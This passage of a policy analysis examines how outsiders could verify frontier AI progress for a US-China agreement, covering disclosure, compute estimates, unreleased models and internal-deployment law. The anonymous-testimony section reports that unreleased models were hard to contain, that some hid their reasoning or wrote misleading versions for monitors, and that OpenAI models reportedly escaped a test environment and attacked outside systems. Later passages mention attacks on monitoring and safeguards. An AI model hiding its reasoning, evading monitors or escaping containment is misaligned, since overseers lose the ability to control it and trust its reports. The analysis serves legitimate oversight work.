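The average of 40 overstates the transparency of the companies that an agreement would cover. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95, but none of the three builds frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. Companies that release their models' weights were not necessarily transparent either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most influential open-weight developers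 on the list, averaged 30.

The exercise also would not have penalized a company for failing to disclose a stronger model it was running internally, a gap that matters for verification. The models it assessed, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), were products such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

The AI Index shows how published figures can mislead when companies withhold others. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this plateau probably understates real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

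Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from the chips a developer used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. If neither is possible, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This last method doesn't help much in checking a compute threshold. If a developer has secretly found a way to get the same scores with a tenth of the compute, the estimate will be about ten times too high and the discovery will stay hidden.

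### From GPT-3 to a reported embargo

OpenAI used to publish details that it now withholds. In January 2020, its researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. According to one formula, ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11%. The GPT-3 paper, published that May, gave the number of parameters, the sources of the training data and the total compute, so outsiders could check the compute figure using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

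The next table applies that rule to models from several developers. For DeepSeek-V3, it uses only the 37 billion parameters active for each token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | The rule cannot be applied |
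| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | The rule cannot be applied |

OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report, which was about a hundred pages long, cited the "competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Google withheld similar details about its next large models. Meta kept publishing for longer, and its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 was among the most detailed that any large developer had produced, but it released Llama 4 a year later without a paper.

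Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a strong tradition of publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some of the seven current and former researchers it interviewed said the laboratory was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer today. Google researchers described that design, which nearly all current language models use, in a 2017 paper. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers it would never approve.

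The sources were anonymous and the policy is not public, so outsiders do not know how many papers the embargo covers or whether it still applies. The conference study ends in 2024, so its data could not reflect the embargo.

### Reasons for withholding, and replies

Most of the reasons AI companies withhold research are commercial. A training method can take years and a great deal of computing power to discover, but a competitor may need only weeks to copy it from a good description. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details private, though he expected that to change.

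Copyright gives companies a separate reason to disclose little about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case over its training data for $1.5 billion. A list of sources could help other copyright holders sue. Copyright does not explain why companies also withhold how much compute they use for training.

One reply to the commercial argument is that secrecy also has disadvantages for companies. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compares how university and company researchers work and notes that academic careers still depend on published papers. Companies recruit from universities, and most new AI PhDs now go into industry. One former DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer" for a researcher. Close contact with universities also brings companies ideas. These are good reasons for a company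 to publish something, but it can get the same benefits from papers that reveal little.

In a narrower reply about code, Coakley and colleagues argue that releasing it reveals no further secrets if the paper already describes the method well enough for others to reproduce it. They concede that having the code would save competitors time. They would let authors withhold code for good reasons but ask them to state those reasons, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

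The safety argument for publishing less predates the present competition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Today's models can do far more harm, so that episode is a poor guide to whether companies are overcautious now.

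Safety is a good reason to withhold some things, such as instructions for removing a model's safeguards. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the number of chips or the length of a training run, which would be of little use to an attacker. Stanford HAI points out that withholding training code also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims. If DeepMind did hold back unflattering results about Gemini, then some withholding protects a company's image rather than safety.

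Almost all of these are reasons not to tell the public. They are weaker objections to confidential reports to a neutral monitor like the one Bostrom suggested. California and the European Union already require some disclosure about the risks of frontier models. Companies would still worry about leaks, particularly if the inspectors included people from a rival state.

### Chinese developers

China publishes more AI research than any other country. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States, although it could not assign 39% to any country and counted only work in English. Among the 100 most-cited papers of that year, 41 had Chinese authors and 46 had American ones. The United States had a larger lead in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025. (Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35, almost the same ratio.) A monitor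 who judged the two countries by their papers would therefore overrate China relative to the United States, at least as a builder of notable models.

The two countries' leading companies also disclose different things. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the model's size, the amount of data, the number of chip-hours and a detailed account of how its engineers had saved computing power. A month later the company released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, with a description of the training method. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of that description in September 2025. No American company had given a comparable account of its own reasoning models when R1 appeared.

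DeepSeek's transparency score is low partly because Wan and colleagues award many of their points for information about data sources, working conditions, customers and usage rules, and DeepSeek says little about those. Someone who wants to follow algorithmic progress will learn more from DeepSeek's papers than the score suggests.

Even detailed figures can be misread. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, and many commentators took this as the cost of building such a model. But the company stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. A monitor who made the same mistake would badly underestimate the computing power the project used.

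Chinese companies are also only partly open. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but in 2025 it offered the largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. It disclosed that Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is more than OpenAI or Google disclose, but not enough to calculate the training compute, because Alibaba did not say how many of the parameters are active for each token. After years of keeping its models closed, Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025.

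Commercial interest probably explains much of this. Releasing open weights helps a company that is behind win users and outside developers, and gives away little that the leader does not already have. A company loses more by being open as it gets closer to the frontier, and Alibaba's decision to withhold its largest models fits this pattern. If commercial interest is the reason, Chinese developers will become harder to observe as they catch up, at a time when other countries have more interest in what they are doing.

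In an agreement between the United States and China, a duty to report model sizes and training methods would require American companies to disclose a good deal that they now keep secret, while DeepSeek has already published much of the equivalent information. The US government might see that as a one-sided concession. Chinese negotiators could answer that their companies had already made their concession by publishing.

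### Limits of counting papers

Counting papers gives each one the same weight. A tally of the 679 papers at NeurIPS in 2017 would have looked much the same without Google's transformer paper. Citations help to separate important papers from trivial ones, but only after a year or two, and they favour widely used tools. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and ten for papers with none. They attribute this partly to software and datasets that others build on, such as Meta's PyTorch. Citation counts also leave out results that companies never published.

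Delayed publication is almost as hard to detect. Suppose a laboratory posts 20 papers a month and begins holding back five of each month's papers for six months. It will post 15 a month for half a year and then return to 20, five of which will be six months old. Outsiders could notice the temporary dip, but it would be easy to miss in a field whose output grew by more than a third in 2025. After that, the counts would look normal, and the delay could continue for years. The faster AI is improving, the more capability a six-month delay conceals.

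Much research also never becomes a paper. Engineers at frontier companies make many small improvements that are worth money together but are too minor for a conference paper. They also learn from failed experiments which ideas to abandon, and a competitor would pay well to know this. Outsiders don't know how much of this work there is, so they can't tell what fraction of the companies' research is published. The 95 notable models are a usable baseline for finished products because customers and researchers can see most of them. A comparable list of research exists only in the companies' own records and the memories of their staff.

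## Evidence about models that companies have not released

Developers sometimes reveal part of what an unreleased model can do by publishing something it produced. In October 2026 OpenAI published proofs that one of its unreleased models had helped generate for hundreds of mathematical problems. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Anthropic's model Claude. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) treats both as public displays of what the companies' private models can do.

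### What a published proof establishes

A proof is unusually good evidence because mathematicians can check it without trusting the company or knowing anything about the model. It shows that, by the day of publication, the company had a model that could produce the proof with whatever help its staff gave. This is a minimum, since the company may have had the model for months and the model may be able to do much harder things.

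A proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. A company with 300 proofs may have attempted 400 problems, which would suggest a very reliable model, or 30,000, which would mean a success rate of 1%. Repeated attempts at one problem are hidden in the same way. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 tries on average, a company that runs 3,000 tries has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the proof will look like one from a model that succeeds every time. If each try cost $1,000, a proof would cost about $1 million on average with the unreliable model and $1,000 with the reliable one.

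Whether this matters depends on what worries the observer. Someone trying to break a code needs only one working method, so a model that usually fails can still be dangerous. A model that runs experiments unsupervised has to be right most of the time, unless its owner can easily identify its successes. Mathematicians often can, since software can check a formal proof. IFP raises the possibility that progress on problems with checkable answers will not carry over to messier tasks, in which case even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence of whether a model could run a laboratory.

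When a company publishes proofs produced by an unreleased model, outsiders can estimate how far ahead that model is by giving the same problems to models already on sale. This works best soon after publication, because later models may have been trained on the published proofs.

In this case voluntary publication made progress easier to observe, but the companies chose what to show. They have good reason to choose mathematics, since a famous proof impresses investors and customers without revealing how the company trained the model. Under an agreement that limited capabilities, such a proof could show that a party had exceeded the limit, but a weak result or no result could not show that a party had complied.

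### Findings that the companies kept back

Cryptography is also mathematics, but publishing a cryptographic result can help people read others' messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

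In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that private discussions began in the summer between AI companies and two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) said that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. This stayed secret for months, and outsiders learned of it in pieces.

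By late November there were rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, an old problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said that the attack was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Two days after the announcement, the NSA called for an immediate upgrade of encryption, following private warnings from the companies, according to Sabin (2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA and two other federal offices said in a statement that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The price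 of Bitcoin fell sharply that week.

The published paper would have misled anyone who tried to guess the restricted findings from it. The paper was about the newer cryptographic standards, while the restricted findings are about other cryptography, and the companies say the two are unrelated. The government's advice to move to the newer standards was a better clue to those findings.

The companies have not said publicly which systems are affected, how much computing power an attack would need, or which models found the weaknesses. VandeHei reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Public accounts of the government's response also differ. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026),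 the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause.

The findings are not public, so the best public evidence is the actions of people who have seen them. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That is expensive, so they probably take the weaknesses seriously. The NSA's urgency is weaker evidence because quantum computers already gave the agency a reason to want the upgrade.

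A company can sometimes prove that it has a secret without revealing it. For example, someone with a practical attack on RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, could publish the factors of a number that nobody else can factor. The companies' findings may be too theoretical to demonstrate this way, but they could still publish a cryptographic hash of their notes, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the text. If they released the notes years later, anyone could check that they matched the hash and so existed when it was published. This would help settle arguments about dates, but a foreign government would learn nothing from the hash until the notes were released.

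An agreement requiring its parties to report dangerous new capabilities would be hardest to follow in cases like this one. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. Such officials would be unlikely to agree to send Beijing a report on it. They might accept a notice saying only that a company had made a serious advance in codebreaking, but the events of that week suggest that even this can cause alarm and prompt people to look for the weakness.

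### Anonymous testimony

On 24 November Axios published the report by Mills, who had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all.

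Neither company denied having such models in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

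Two dozen is a lot of sources, but it is hard to know how many had used the models themselves. People can be familiar with a debate because they took part in it or heard about it from a colleague. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies.

Several sources who agree about an unreleased model are weaker evidence if they got their information from each other or from the same place. Suppose a source is twice as likely to call a model uncontrollable if it is than if it isn't. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is uncontrollable should raise that to 67% after hearing one such source, and to 97% after hearing five independent ones. If all five are repeating what they heard at the same meeting, the analyst should stay at 67%.

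The sources' motives differ. Employees who want slower development have a reason to describe the models as frightening, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. A company that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic has, may not mind a story about how powerful its technology is. But some employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which a publicity department would not have planted.

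Other evidence supports some of the claims. The proofs and the cryptographic findings came from unreleased models, so such models exist and are very strong in at least some fields. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of outside organisations, which fits the claim that the models are hard to contain. The claim that they are "far more powerful" is harder to assess because the sources gave no measurement, and researchers disagree about whether progress has sped up.

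A foreign government could read the Axios report but could not question its sources. It might also suspect that Washington or the companies had arranged the story. To make much use of such testimony, the parties to an agreement would have to give employees a protected way to speak to inspectors.

### Whether the strongest models will stay inside

A year before the Axios report, AI researchers were split on whether companies would release their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left them. One question was what companies would do with a model that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed it, ten expected companies to keep the model internal,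 four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, on government intervention or on the version of the model.

On a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to give competitors a tool for catching up. Participants in ten interviews argued that computing power is scarce. If $100,000 of it can do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, as one participant suggested, selling it to customers may be a waste. Participants in six interviews mentioned security, including the risk that outsiders would copy a released model's abilities by training on its answers.

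The main reason participants gave for doubting that companies would keep models secret was money. Companies have to show investors growing revenue, and one start-up founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy because an unreleased model earns nothing. In seven interviews, participants raised the possibility that the government would step in. Some also expected news to get out anyway, since insiders leak and companies like to boast.

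With only twenty people, the true share expecting secrecy could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, even if Field and colleagues had chosen them at random. But they invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. The reasons the participants gave are therefore more useful than the percentages.

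One participant described a compromise in which a company keeps its strongest model private and sells smaller models trained to imitate it. This would satisfy investors and still protect the company's lead. To an outside observer, the company would appear to be releasing new models normally, even as the gap between its public and private models grew.

### Why internal use leaves few traces

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to deploy a growing number of their models only internally, possibly for as long as they used them. Outsiders would then have no public release of those models to observe.

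Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal deployment produces none of the user reports, outside tests and press coverage that follow a public release, so information leaves the company only when it chooses to disclose it. This is probably too strong, since employees talk to reporters and models sometimes cause trouble on other people's computers. From outside, a data centre where AI agents do research for its owner looks much like one where models answer customers' questions.

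An outsider also cannot tell from a company's public product how the company uses the underlying model internally. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. They can use it for research with little supervision, letting it read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

Internal models can change without anyone announcing a new version, because they have no customers who need a stable product. A company that updates its internal model every week will have used about 13 versions by the time it files a quarterly report, and a system that an inspector approved in January might be quite different by March. Kwon and Casper add that the boundaries of such a system are hard to draw when it can call on other models and alter their code.

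Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, count a deployment as internal only if the developer alone can use the system. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also include models that the public can use, if the company uses them for work such as AI research or training. The wider definition is better for an agreement, because under the narrower one a company could exempt its most important research model from the rules by selling access to it.

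### What the law requires

Three laws already cover some internal use, and several bills are before Congress. The table draws largely on Kwon and Casper's comparison and on a summary of a newer bill in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who receives the information | What a rival state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence; the public sees the company's safety framework | The published framework |
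| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; duties due to begin in January 2027 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | A state office, mostly in confidence | The published framework |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Safety framework; incident reports; a detailed report when a model goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office, in confidence | Only what companies also publish |
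| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025; not law | Code, data and model weights on request, but enforcement only for models released externally | The Department of Energy, with annual updates to Congress | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not law | Published safety framework; incident reports; licensed outside verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask for incident reports | The published framework |

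SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that the laws leave important terms undefined, such as using a model "extensively". The quarterly summaries don't include the test results behind them, and neither law provides for an independent check. California protects certain employees who report problems, but New York had no such protection when Kwon and Casper compared the laws. New York officials can, however, use the state's registration rule to identify which companies to watch.

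The Risk Evaluation Act would give officials stronger powers but a poor way of deciding when to use them. They could demand a model's weights, but only if they knew which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that a company used only internally.

European law is the most interesting for an international agreement because it already requires American companies to report to a foreign authority. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code of practice requires a model report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that enforcement for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. But the companies accept these duties largely because they want European customers. They must submit the detailed report when they put a model on the market, so European regulators would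 learn much less about a model that a company never sold in Europe. The Act does cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those built only for scientific research, and companies and regulators can disagree about where research ends.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter this year. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft in the House, and Enterprise DNA says that arguments over preemption (federal law overriding state law) have stalled it. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*)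 thinks a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe could follow. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties on internal use, outsiders would lose some of the little information they now have about unreleased models.

### What Washington learns by other means

The federal government already sees more than these laws require. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the cyber capability tests are classified and that the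 order creates no licensing system.

The process may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market until the company improved their security. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows.

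The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but a foreign government that does not know the testing rules cannot tell whether American testing is strict or a formality.

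Outside auditors might eventually provide some of this evidence. In September, six companies signed a four-point accord centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since promised to hire an auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

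### Proposals for wider disclosure

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up the most specific list of what companies should disclose about models they use internally. It covers four subjects:

- Capabilities: scores on tests related to AI research, any sudden jump in a field such as hacking, and the share of the company's internal AI use that goes to these models.
- Usage: the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
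- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- Governance: which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

They suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details.

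Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before they start using a model internally, and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. In return, the government might help with energy supplies and security. IFP wants companies to publish how far they have automated their research, and wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. It doesn't expect foreign companies to be as forthcoming, so it also wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development.

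Some disclosure about unreleased models already happens. Anthropic has said that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview, and it published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it. Charnock and colleagues use such examples to argue that fuller disclosure would be a modest step.

The security objection is strongest for safety measures, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or even one of the models, evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details from the public but let outsiders test the safeguards. They report that a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

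Commercial secrecy is a better argument against disclosing how a company uses its computing power. Competitors could learn of a new training run long before the model appeared, or find out which parts of its work a company had automated. News that a company was moving computing power from customers to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose delaying some disclosures and replacing exact figures with relative ones. A company could set its January level of internal computing at 100 and report 250 for December, which would show rapid growth without revealing the amount. Relative figures could not be used to enforce a compute threshold.

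Confidential reports would meet most of the commercial objections, but an agreement would need a recipient that both the American and Chinese governments trusted. Anthropic and OpenAI gave unreleased versions of some of their safeguards to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute and its American counterpart found ways round the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. This is only a partial precedent for showing unreleased material to a foreign government, because Britain is a close ally of the United States and the companies chose to cooperate.

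## Statistical estimates of progress that outsiders cannot see

Until both governments trust somebody to receive confidential reports, each will have to estimate the other's unpublished progress from the models the other's companies release. One way is to compare models trained with about the same amount of compute. If two companies trained such models in the same month and one model does much better in tests, its developer probably knows something the other company doesn't.

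### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 language models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, corrected it for lucky guesses and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

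The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to 1 and 88% to 2, so each further unit adds fewer percentage points to the score.

The compute term uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to 69%.

The period term has one value for each of three release periods, whoever built the model. It measures what Mertens and colleagues call shared algorithmic progress, and it was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first. They convert this difference into compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising ten to the power of the result, which gives 7.5. A developer in the last period therefore needed 7.5 times less compute than one in the first to reach the same score.

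The "secret sauce" is the developer term, which is the same for every model from one company. Mertens and colleagues estimate it for ten well-known developers and compare each with a group of small ones. They estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia are about 61 times as efficient.

The residual is what the other terms do not explain. It varies widely even within one company. A model at the 90th percentile is 41 times more compute-efficient than one at the 10th.

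Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the residual explains 47%. But for the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute between 80% and 90% of performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Better methods mattered more at lower levels of performance. The compute needed to reach a score of about 15% fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 if small developers are included.

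If compute explains nearly everything at the frontier, a monitor can follow the frontier from outside by tracking chips and money, which are harder to hide than methods. For example, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, though much of that computing serves customers.

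### How firm the numbers are

The midpoints of the first and last periods, the start of April 2023 and mid-November 2024, are about 19 months apart. A 7.5-fold gain over that time averages to a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the gain was not steady. The period term reached 0.70 by the middle period and then fell slightly, so all of the measured gain came in roughly the first ten months.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models go into it. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on their ten major developers alone, and then on the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models. Converting their coefficients into compute gives these results:

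| Models in the regression | Number of models | Shared gain over 19 months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51-fold | 11-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are statistically indistinguishable from no gain. A figure of 3.5 a year is therefore a reasonable middle guess, but it is too uncertain to write into a treaty as a constant.

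The frontier result depends partly on guesses about compute. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate, also speculative, for xAI's Grok 4, which was released later the same year. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the regression attributes gains from better methods to compute and makes GPT-4.5 look less efficient than it is. In the results, GPT-4.5 appears much less efficient than OpenAI's other models.

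Mertens and colleagues saw this risk and repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's figures. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute is still the largest contributor. But they put DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the rule of thumb gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the parameters active for each token, as in the earlier table, gives a figure 18 times lower. DeepSeek would then have used only about four times as much compute as Meta used for Llama 2 70B. That increase would explain roughly a quarter of the rise in the top score from 30% to 73%, though this correction is rough because changing the compute figures would also change the 0.79. Activating only part of a model for each token is an improvement in method, but they counted it as extra compute.

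The study provides little information about the companies most relevant to an agreement. Its central estimates make OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI roughly ten times as efficient as small developers, but it includes few of their models. OpenAI's 95% range runs from one-fifth to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The two companies with the largest measured advantage, Microsoft and Nvidia, have released the weights of many of their models, and some of the advantage the regression measures may not be secret. For instance, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model's compute total does not include the teacher's compute.

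The sample contains only released models whose compute somebody has disclosed or estimated, and most come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. If a company saves its best methods for internal models, its measured efficiency will reflect only its released products. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because their data did not include the compute such models use while answering. The sample ends in March 2025, and the most capable models since then have been reasoning models.

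### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded in 2024 that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient, or 2.8 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate each other.

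That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Correcting the formulas in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, which had led developers to use too little data for the size of their models, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

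This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope would change the total considerably. The study also stops at inventions from 2023 and includes no experiments of its own on training data. Even so, if most efficiency gains appear only as developers use more compute, an effective limit on compute would also slow the gains that threaten to make the limit obsolete. A developer working in secret on a small cluster would also benefit less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

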